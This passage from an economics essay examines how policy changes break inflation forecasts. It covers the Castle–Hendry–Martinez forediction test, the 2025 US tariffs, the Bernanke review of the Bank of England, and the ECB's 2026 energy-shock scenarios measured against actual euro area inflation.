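where μ and μ\* are average inflation before and after, leaving aside the policy change. The term μ\* − μ is the familiar location shift. The other term is zero as long as policy stays the same, so wrong coefficients can go unnoticed for years. Once the government acts, it has the same effect on forecasts as a shift in the average and produces errors in one direction.

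Suppose a subsidy would lower inflation by 2.7 points if suppliers passed it on in full. A forecaster whose data contain only small tax cuts, where suppliers passed on half the savings to consumers, would predict a fall of 1.35 points. If the law forces suppliers to pass on the whole subsidy, inflation will be 1.35 points lower than forecast for as long as the subsidy affects the annual rate. This resembles the Lucas critique, but the error can arise even if people's expectations don't change, as long as the old relation is a poor guide to the new policy.

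Castle, Hendry and Martinez use "forediction" to mean a forecast together with the story a policymaker tells to explain it and justify a decision. They argue that repeated forecast failure need not discredit the model but almost always discredits the story. Their example is Apollo 13, the moon mission that turned back after an oxygen tank exploded. The failed forecast of its landing time refuted NASA's account of what the mission would achieve, but not Newton's laws, which NASA then used to bring the crew home. The Bank's August 2022 forecast is similar, because a new event made its account of the coming winter wrong but didn't show that its model of energy bills was wrong.

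They propose a test that a policymaker can run before changing policy:

1. Build a model of the policy instrument, such as an interest rate or a tax rate.
2. Add a step variable for every date in the sample, equal to 1 up to that date and 0 afterwards. There are too many to estimate together, so an algorithm adds them in blocks and keeps the significant ones. These mark the dates when the instrument's average shifted.
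3. Add those step variables to the model of inflation and test whether they are jointly significant.

If the inflation model is right, past shifts in the policy instrument should have affected inflation only through that instrument, so the added variables should have no further explanatory power. If they are significant, the relation between policy and inflation changed when policy changed, and the model is unsafe for forecasting inflation after the next policy change. With 100 observations and a 1% significance level, the algorithm keeps about one irrelevant step by chance. In simulations, the final test rejected sound models about as often as its significance level implied.

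Testing a model against past policy changes is useful for instruments that governments have changed several times. Britain changed its main VAT rate in 2008, 2010 and 2011, so a forecaster could have checked whether a model handled those changes. The test offers little help with a measure that has no precedent. British data from 1997 to 2021 include no period in which the state paid part of every household's energy bill, so a forecaster using them would have no past shift to test.

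The guarantee can also bias models later re-estimated on data from those months. In October 2022 it limited the rise in household energy prices to about 25%, when the earlier surge in wholesale prices would have raised them by nearly 75%. It then held them steady while wholesale prices fell. A model that ignores the guarantee will therefore understate how strongly wholesale prices normally affect bills. Forecasters know the subsidy's size and dates, so they can avoid this by including it as a separate variable. A dummy for the whole period would also protect the estimates, but it would discard information about how households responded.

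### The US tariffs of 2025

Unlike subsidies, tariffs raise the prices consumers pay. The direct effect follows the same formula. If imported goods make up a tenth of consumer spending and the average tariff rises by 20 percentage points, full pass-through would raise prices by about 2%. If the average tariff rises by 10 points and firms pass on half, the effect is 0.5%.

Both the tariff rate and the pass-through were uncertain in 2025. On 2 April, President Trump announced a tariff of at least 10% on most imports and much higher rates for dozens of countries. The higher rates took effect on 9 April, and he suspended most of them the same day, after sharp falls in share and bond prices. Tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% and then fell to 30% in May. A forecaster who followed the convention of using announced policy would have produced very different forecasts over those weeks.

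The median projections of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee for inflation at the end of 2025 show how forecasts changed. They use the Fed's preferred index of consumer spending prices.

| Date of projection | Inflation at the end of 2025 (%) |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.5 |
| March 2025 | 2.7 |
| June 2025 | 3.0 |
| September 2025 | 3.0 |

Actual inflation was just under 3%. The December 2024 projection, made before Trump took office, was about 0.4 points too low, and the June projection was close. Annual inflation on the more widely quoted CPI rose from 2.3% in April to 3.0% in September and was 2.7% in December. Prices of goods other than food and energy, which tariffs affect most, had barely changed over the year to April but rose by 1.5% over the year to September.

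The rise in goods prices suggests that the tariffs raised inflation, but by far less than if the April rates had been passed on in full. Importers had stocked up before the tariffs began, many goods were exempt, and some firms accepted lower profits. The accuracy of the June projection is weak evidence that the committee had judged the tariffs' effect correctly, because cheaper petrol and slower rent rises were also holding inflation down. A government shutdown prevented the October CPI from being collected and distorted the data for the following months, so the end of 2025 is a poor period for precise comparisons.

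Past data offered little guidance because the only recent precedent, the tariffs of 2018–19, covered a much smaller range of goods. The test that Castle, Hendry and Martinez propose would have had only that episode to work with. Policy also reacted to prices, as it had in Britain. In November 2025 the US government removed tariffs on coffee, beef, bananas and some other foods after complaints about their cost.

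### The measures of 2026

The war with Iran has brought a new round of government interventions. Malacalza (2026), in *Energy price spike*, a survey for the EU agency Eurofound, found that member states had responded in broadly similar ways, trying to soften the immediate impact and, in the longer run, to diversify their energy sources and reduce their dependence. By the autumn much of the pressure was on motor fuel prices, the subject of Euronews' *How European governments are trying to ease the fuel price shock* (2026).

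Fuel taxes are a simple case for a forecaster. Suppose petrol costs 190 pence a litre and the government cuts duty by 10 pence. With VAT at 20% on top of the duty, the price falls by 12 pence, or 6.3%. If fuel makes up 3% of the index, annual inflation is about 0.2 percentage points lower for a year and rises by a similar amount when the cut ends, provided petrol stations pass on both changes in full.

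The end date is harder to forecast. In March 2022 the British government cut fuel duty by 5 pence a litre for one year, and then repeatedly renewed the cut. Forecasters who relied on announced policy kept including a rise in duty that didn't happen. The resulting errors were small because the cut was small, but they all had the same sign, and forecasters could have avoided them by assuming another renewal.

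In October 2026 the Cyprus Fiscal Council, which monitors the country's public finances, called for temporary support for vulnerable households instead of broad tax cuts (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus fiscal council warns against broad tax cuts to fight inflation*, 2026). Cash payments to poorer households generally do not directly lower the price index, so inflation would be higher during the shock than under tax cuts but would not rebound afterwards. The forecaster would need to estimate only how much the payments added to spending, which is a small effect if few households receive them.

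Estimates from 2022 may not apply to the new measures. Lis (2026), in *A tale of two energy crises*, stresses that the conditions in which a crisis begins matter. A subsidy that adds to demand raises other prices more when the economy is short of workers and capacity, as Britain's was in 2022, than when it has some to spare. How much governments can afford is also uncertain, and Muggenthaler-Gerathewohl (2026), in *Assessing the scope for compensatory fiscal measures*, examines this for the euro area. A forecaster in late 2026 has to allow for different possible measures as well as different possible oil prices, and the two are linked because governments are more likely to intervene when oil prices are higher.

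## Scenarios in place of a single forecast, and the energy shock of 2026

Central banks publish projections even when nobody can assign reliable probabilities to future oil prices or to how governments will respond to them. In 2024 Ben Bernanke advised the Bank of England to rely less on a single forecast and more on scenarios. The war with Iran has since tested that approach, most clearly at the ECB, which published alternative scenarios with its projections in March, June and September 2026.

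### Forecasts, intervals and scenarios

A forecast gives the outcome the forecaster thinks most likely, usually conditional on some assumptions. An interval adds a range and the probability that the actual outcome will be inside it. A scenario works out what would follow from a set of assumptions, with no claim about how likely they are. "Inflation will be 3%" is a forecast, and "if oil reaches $145 a barrel, inflation will be 4.4%" is a scenario. If oil stays at $90, the forecast can still be wrong, but the scenario remains untested.

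Intervals built from past errors are the most fragile of the three when the economy changes, because they assume that future errors will have the same average and spread. If the errors are normally distributed, one can easily calculate how often the usual 95% interval would contain the outcome after a change in either.

| Change after the forecaster builds the interval | Outturns inside the "95%" interval |
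|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Typical error doubles | 68% |
| Average error moves from zero to twice the typical error | 50% |
| Both | 48% |
| Average error moves to four times the typical error | 2% |

Re-estimating the interval as new errors arrive corrects it only slowly. Suppose a forecaster has 20 past errors of 0.6 points, about the Bank of England's typical one-year error before Covid, followed by four of 3.7 points, its typical error afterwards. The RMSE over all 24 is 1.6 points, less than half the 3.7 the forecaster now needs. If errors then shrink again, the four large ones will keep the interval too wide for years.

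The width of a forecast interval therefore depends largely on which past errors it is built from. According to the ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area* (2026), published in June, the projections for average inflation in 2025 were within 0.1 points of the outturn. An interval based on those errors would have been far too narrow for the second quarter of 2026, for which staff expected their year-ahead error to be 1.5 points. One based on the errors of 2021–24 would have been too wide to be of much use. In its March projections, the ECB (2026) left uncertainty bands out of its inflation charts because past errors were no longer a reliable guide, and offered scenarios instead.

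### Bernanke's review

The Bank of England's governing body commissioned the review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, in July 2023, when British inflation was still far above target. Bernanke (2024) drew on about 60 interviews, three weeks at the Bank during a forecast round and a comparison with six other central banks. He found that the Bank's accuracy had worsened significantly, but that the other central banks and British forecasters had done about as badly. He concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable.

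Forecasters who do equally badly may all have made the same mistake, and Bernanke partly allows for this. He writes that any faults in method were common to central banks in general.

He most strongly criticised the Bank's software and models. Some key software was out of date, staff had too little time to maintain the models, and COMPASS, the main model, had significant shortcomings. Years of makeshift fixes had made the system so unwieldy that staff struggled to run alternative scenarios or learn from past errors. He also criticised the habit of starting each forecast from the previous one and adjusting it slightly, which can hide a change in the economy.

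Of his 12 recommendations, these bear most directly on the errors after 2020:

- Replace COMPASS or thoroughly overhaul it.
- Model wages and prices so that each can affect the other gradually, and include a detailed energy sector.
- Base inflation expectations on evidence, without assuming that long-term expectations always stay near the target.
- Have staff report large errors and their sources, and consider abrupt changes to key assumptions when errors persist.
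- Publish selected scenarios with the main forecast, and give that forecast less emphasis.
- Abolish the fan charts, which in his view had weak foundations and attracted little public attention.

The recommendation on wages and prices describes the kind of model that Bernanke had built with Blanchard, and the later British version of that model helped explain why inflation fell slowly. The recommendation on expectations has less support from the British work, because it found that expectations had stayed close to the target. That recommendation may matter more in a future shock.

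The Bank has acted on part of this advice. It has improved COMPASS but not replaced it, and has published evaluations of its errors. In May 2025 it also published two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

### What the Bank-watchers thought

In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected 28 responses from academics, City economists and former members of the Monetary Policy Committee. Several contributors were dismayed that the review had been necessary. David Hendry and John Muellbauer asked what the Bank had been doing to need such basic advice about data and models. Chris Giles of the Financial Times asked how its managers had let the modelling get into "such a mess".

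Hendry's own theory suggests a further objection. A shift in average inflation would make even a richer model forecast badly, and Bernanke's list of what a new framework should contain includes no method for adapting forecasts after such a shift. His closest advice is to consider abrupt changes when errors persist, which leaves the matter to the judgement of staff and committee.

The response to scenarios was mixed. Tomasz Wieladek thought they could be a very effective addition. Kate Barker, a former committee member, agreed that the fan charts had probably outlived their usefulness but thought scenarios less suited to uncertainty about how a known shock will feed through the economy. Charles Goodhart pointed out that the number of possible scenarios is huge, so choosing among them is even more ad hoc than drawing a fan chart. Michael Grady considered the loss of the fan charts a step backwards.

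An economist who did not contribute a chapter told the editors that the way forecasts were presented had not caused the inflation. On this view, the committee's judgements about the economy would have driven its decisions in any format. This is hard to dispute for 2021, when the Bank's main forecast was far too low and its fan charts gave little probability to the inflation that followed. Scenarios could have helped only if someone had proposed one in which gas prices rose several-fold and the committee had taken it seriously.

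### The case for scenarios

The main advantage of scenarios is that they let a committee test a decision against more than one future. The ECB did this twice in 2026. In June it raised interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point and described the rise as appropriate across its scenarios (Funds Society, *ECB raises interest rates by 25 basis points*). In September it raised rates again, and its president, Christine Lagarde, said the decision was right for all three scenarios (Il Foglio, *The ECB raises interest rates*, 2026).

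That claim is easier to accept for the worse scenarios than for the mild one. In June's milder scenario, which assumed further interest rate rises, inflation would be 1.8% in both 2027 and 2028, below the 2% target. The miss would be small, though, and the committee could reverse its decision later.

Bernanke hoped that scenarios would also show the public how a central bank would respond to events. The ECB's scenarios cannot do this, because they keep monetary and fiscal policy as in the baseline. In June's severe scenario, inflation reaches 5.3% in 2027, but ECB staff note that higher interest rates or government support would probably offset part of that. Ben Nelson, one of the Bank-watchers, wanted scenarios in which policy responds. Peter Westaway cautioned that households and investors act on the interest rates that markets expect, so a scenario with a different path for rates would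 also have to change today's share prices, bond yields and exchange rate. Ben Nabarro worried that scenarios could make it easier for committee members to "duck" the central questions of strategy.

A committee that attaches no probabilities to its scenarios still has to act as if it had some. Suppose that the right interest rate is 2.5% if energy prices fall and 4% if they go on rising, and that the cost of a mistake grows with its square. If p is the probability that prices go on rising, the best rate is

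2.5 + 1.5p

A committee that chooses 2.8% is acting as if p were 20%, and one that chooses 3.25% is acting as if it were 50%. Leaving p out of the published report avoids false precision, but it also hides the committee's most important judgement from outsiders.

ECB staff assigned no probabilities to their June scenarios, but they derived the energy prices from financial options, whose prices imply a probability distribution for future oil and gas prices. The milder scenario used the 25th percentile of that distribution, the adverse one the 75th and the severe one the 95th. This method is practical because staff did not have to imagine how the war might go. The percentiles are not the odds of each scenario, though, because option prices include what buyers will pay for protection. A price is also much less likely to stay at its 95th percentile for more than two years than to reach it in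 a single quarter.

Scenarios are also hard to score. If a fan chart's band is meant to contain 90% of outturns, about 36 of 40 should fall inside it, and 25 would be good evidence that the band was too narrow. Aikman asks how anyone could hold a committee to account for its scenarios in the same way. A scenario combines several assumptions that never all come true together. Outsiders can still check whether the range of scenarios was wide enough, and whether inflation responded to energy prices as staff assumed. ECB staff have begun to work on the problem. *Narratives and risks* (Fonseca, 2026) presents a toolkit for evaluating scenarios and applies it to the conflict.

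### How much of a scenario comes from the model

Readers can use the June projections to separate the effect of higher energy prices from the effect of assuming that they spread further. Besides the scenarios, staff published a sensitivity analysis that used the same percentiles for oil and gas prices but kept their models' standard pass-through. The table shows the effect on inflation in percentage points, compared with the baseline.

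| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile, energy prices alone | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Adverse scenario | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| 95th percentile, energy prices alone | +1.2 | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Severe scenario | +1.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

Inflation in the adverse scenario is almost the same as in the calculation with energy prices alone. The severe scenario adds nearly a percentage point in 2027, mostly because staff assumed that a large shock has stronger effects on other prices and on wages. The comparison is not exact, because the scenarios came from one model and the sensitivity analysis from an average of several, and the scenarios also include a loss of confidence that reduces output. Even so, most of the extra inflation in the severe scenario comes from the assumed energy prices.

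### The ECB's projections for 2026

The war began on 28 February, so the December projections could not account for it. In March, staff moved the cut-off date for energy prices to two days before they finished the projections, and averaged prices over three days instead of the usual ten so that every price came from after the outbreak. They also published the earlier version.

| Projection | Cut-off date for energy prices | Inflation in 2026 (%) | Inflation in 2027 (%) |
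|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 26 November | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| March, early version | 4 March | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| March, final | 11 March | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| June | 21 May | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| September | 19 August | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The September figures come from Lane (2026), in *Outlook for the euro area economy*, a set of lecture slides.

Most of the revisions followed the oil price. The assumed average for 2026 rose from about $62 a barrel in December to $81 in March and $97 in June. In March, futures prices implied a peak of around $90 in the second quarter and then a fall, and in June they again implied a fairly quick decline. As in 2021, the path implied by futures was too low more than once in a row. ECB staff attribute about 70% of their small forecast error for the first quarter of 2026 to energy.

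### What happened to prices

Inflation was 1.9% in February, 2.6% in March and 3.0% in April. The next table gives the figures for later months, taken from Eurostat's *Annual inflation up to 4.0% in the euro area* (2026). The November figure is the first estimate, reported in Xinhua's *Eurozone inflation falls to 3.7 pct in November* (2026).

| 2026 | Headline (%) | Core (%) | Energy (%) | Food, alcohol and tobacco (%) |
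|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3.2 | 2.6 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| June | 2.8 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| July | 2.9 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| August | 3.2 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 1.1 |
| September | 3.8 | 2.5 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| October | 4.0 | 2.6 | 21.0 | 1.5 |
| November (estimate) | 3.7 | 2.4 | 18.1 | 1.7 |

Energy accounts for the whole rise in inflation over the year to October 2026. Its contribution to the annual rate rose by almost 2 points, from −0.08 in October 2025 to +1.89, while headline inflation rose by 1.9 points. All other prices together contributed slightly less than a year earlier. Inflation in individual countries differed widely from the average. In October 2026 it was 5.6% in Italy, up from 1.3% a year earlier, and 2.9% in Germany.

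If December's rate is close to November's, inflation will average slightly over 3.0% in 2026. The December 2025 projection would then be about 1.1 percentage points too low and the final March projection about 0.4 points too low. The June and September projections would be almost exactly right, but this overstates how well staff forecast the year. By June they already knew the figures for the first four months, and their errors for the rest of the year partly cancelled out. In September they cut their projection for average food inflation in 2026 from 2.6% to 1.9% and raised the one for energy from 8.4% to 9.3%, while the headline projection stayed at 3.0%.

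The quarterly projections are a stricter test. In June, staff expected inflation of 3.4% in both the third and fourth quarters. Inflation was 3.3% in the third quarter but averaged almost 3.9% in October and November. The September projection of 3.6% for the fourth quarter will be right only if inflation falls to about 3.1% in December.

### Which scenario came closest

The ECB published two scenarios with its March baseline and three with its June baseline. Oil and gas prices are for the second quarter in the March projections and for the third quarter in the June projections.

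| | Oil ($ a barrel) | Gas (€ per MWh) | Inflation in 2026 (%) | Inflation in 2027 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March baseline | 90 | 50 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| March adverse | 119 | 87 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| March severe | 145 | 106 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| June milder | 88 | 41 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| June baseline | 103 | 48 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| June adverse | 122 | 60 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| June severe | 166 | 98 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

The outcome for 2026 will be almost exactly halfway between the baseline and the adverse scenario in the March projections, so neither was clearly closer. *Eurozone at a Crossroads*, from razomua.media, reports that Lagarde placed the economy between the two that spring. All three March paths got the timing wrong, because they assumed that energy prices would peak in the second quarter, whereas consumer energy inflation was still rising in October.

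The baseline was the closest of the June projections to actual inflation for the year as a whole. The adverse scenario's annual average was 0.3 points higher than the baseline's. Because the scenarios differ from the baseline only from the third quarter, this meant inflation about 0.6 points higher in the second half, or roughly 4% compared with 3.4% in the baseline. Inflation averaged 3.5% from July to November, close to the baseline, but by the autumn it was nearer the adverse path.

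Gas moved further from the baseline than oil did. On the day of the ECB's September meeting, gas reached nearly €80 per megawatt hour, between the adverse and severe assumptions for that quarter, although one day's price is a poor guide to the quarterly average. In late October, oil was at $108 a barrel, between the baseline and the adverse scenario. No published scenario combined moderately expensive oil with very expensive gas, because the ECB used the same percentile for both prices in each scenario.

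### Why the shock was smaller than in 2022

The 2026 shock mainly affected oil, while gas was at first slightly cheaper than the ECB had assumed. Between March and June, the ECB raised its assumed oil price for 2026 by 19% but cut its assumed gas price by 1.6%. Euro area energy inflation fell from 10.8% in May to 8.5% in June, partly because of temporary government measures, which ECB staff expected to have most of their effect in the second quarter.

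The reasons gas stayed fairly cheap at first have to be inferred. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, interrupted deliveries of both oil and liquefied natural gas, but Europe did not lose its largest supplier of pipeline gas, as it had in 2022. The war also began at the end of winter, when demand for gas falls. Traders expected a short conflict, which would have made it reasonable to put off buying for the next winter. These explanations fit the later rise in gas prices, as the war went on and the need to fill storage became more urgent.

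The June 2026 assumptions implied full-year price increases of 40% for oil, 26% for gas and 7% for electricity compared with 2025. By comparison, wholesale gas in the last quarter of 2021 cost more than six times as much as a year earlier. Gas and electricity prices affect most firms' costs, while expensive oil mainly raises prices at the petrol pump.

Euro area inflation was also lower at the start, at 1.9% the month before the war, compared with more than 5% before Russia invaded Ukraine. ECB staff list weaker demand, a looser labour market, fewer supply bottlenecks and less government support as reasons to expect smaller effects on other prices this time. Pay per employee grew by 3.9% in 2025, and they expected growth of 3.2% in 2026. A stronger euro and cheap Chinese goods were holding down import prices. The staff also give two reasons the effects could be larger: people remember the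 last period of high inflation, and the shock is more global.

Core inflation has so far been consistent with this account, at 2.4% in both February and November. Bert Colijn, an economist at the bank ING, thinks firms are still absorbing most of the extra energy cost in their profit margins.

### Did the lessons of 2022 help?

The later cut-off date clearly improved the March projection. Using energy prices from a week later raised projected inflation for 2026 from 2.3% to 2.6%, which removed about 0.3 points of a 0.7-point error. The ECB plans to keep later cut-off dates.

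The case for the new treatment of pass-through is weaker. ECB staff had concluded that their main model understated how strongly a large energy shock spreads to other prices. In one of their machine-learning models, large inflationary shocks had about 1.5 times the effect of medium-sized ones. Staff therefore made a limited upward adjustment to the baseline. In the adverse and severe scenarios, they assumed much stronger effects on food, core prices, expectations and wages, though still weaker than those of 2021–24.

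In June they raised their projection for core inflation in 2026 from 2.3% to 2.5%, partly for this reason. The average for the year will probably be about 2.4%, so the revision made little difference to the projection's accuracy. They also raised their projection for food inflation, which then fell. That adjustment may still have been right, because food prices also depend on harvests and on commodities such as cocoa and coffee, and higher fertiliser and energy costs take many months to affect shop prices. Better modelling of pass-through does not explain the accurate headline projection for 2026, because the model changes mostly concerned effects that the baseline placed in 2027.

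The range between the March baseline and the adverse scenario contained the outcome, while an interval built on the errors of 2025 would have missed it. Extending the range to 4.4% made it likely to contain almost anything that could happen by December, so a forecaster who published only a range of 2.6% to 4.4% would have been right but given readers little information.

### Other forecasters

Other forecasters also underestimated inflation in 2026, and by the summer ECB staff were closer than most. Forecasts for the year published between April and June ranged from 2.6% at the IMF to 3.0% at the European Commission, which matched the staff figure. The ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters gave 2.7%.

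Professional forecasters in the ECB's third-quarter survey still expected inflation of 2.7% in 2026, 2.2% in 2027 and 2.0% in 2028 (ECB, 2026). Given inflation in the first half of 2026, their forecast for the year implied an average of just under 3% in the second half, about half a point below the actual average from July to November. They had seen three months of inflation at around 3% and expected it to go no higher. Their forecast of 2.4% for core inflation looks accurate, but like the staff, they were wrong about energy. Their expectation of 2.0% for 2031 suggests that they did not think the shock had changed inflation's long-run average.

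### The projections that 2027 will test

The scenarios published in June differ far more for 2027 than for 2026, with 2027 inflation at 1.8% in the milder one and 5.3% in the severe one. The ECB raised its 2027 baseline from 2.3% to 2.5% in September, before the highest monthly inflation figures came out. Staff expected the indirect effects of expensive energy to be strongest in the second half of 2027, so the stability of core inflation up to November is weak evidence against those effects.

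Colijn thinks that firms may only be delaying their price increases, and that a cold winter could push gas prices higher. If he is right, core inflation will rise through 2027, and the staff's adjustment for second-round effects, which looked unnecessary in 2026, will have been too small. If wage growth keeps slowing and gas gets cheaper, staff will have adjusted for effects that never came. No one can compare the ECB's year-ahead errors in this shock with those of 2022 until March 2027, when the first year-ahead forecasts made after the outbreak of war can be checked against actual inflation.
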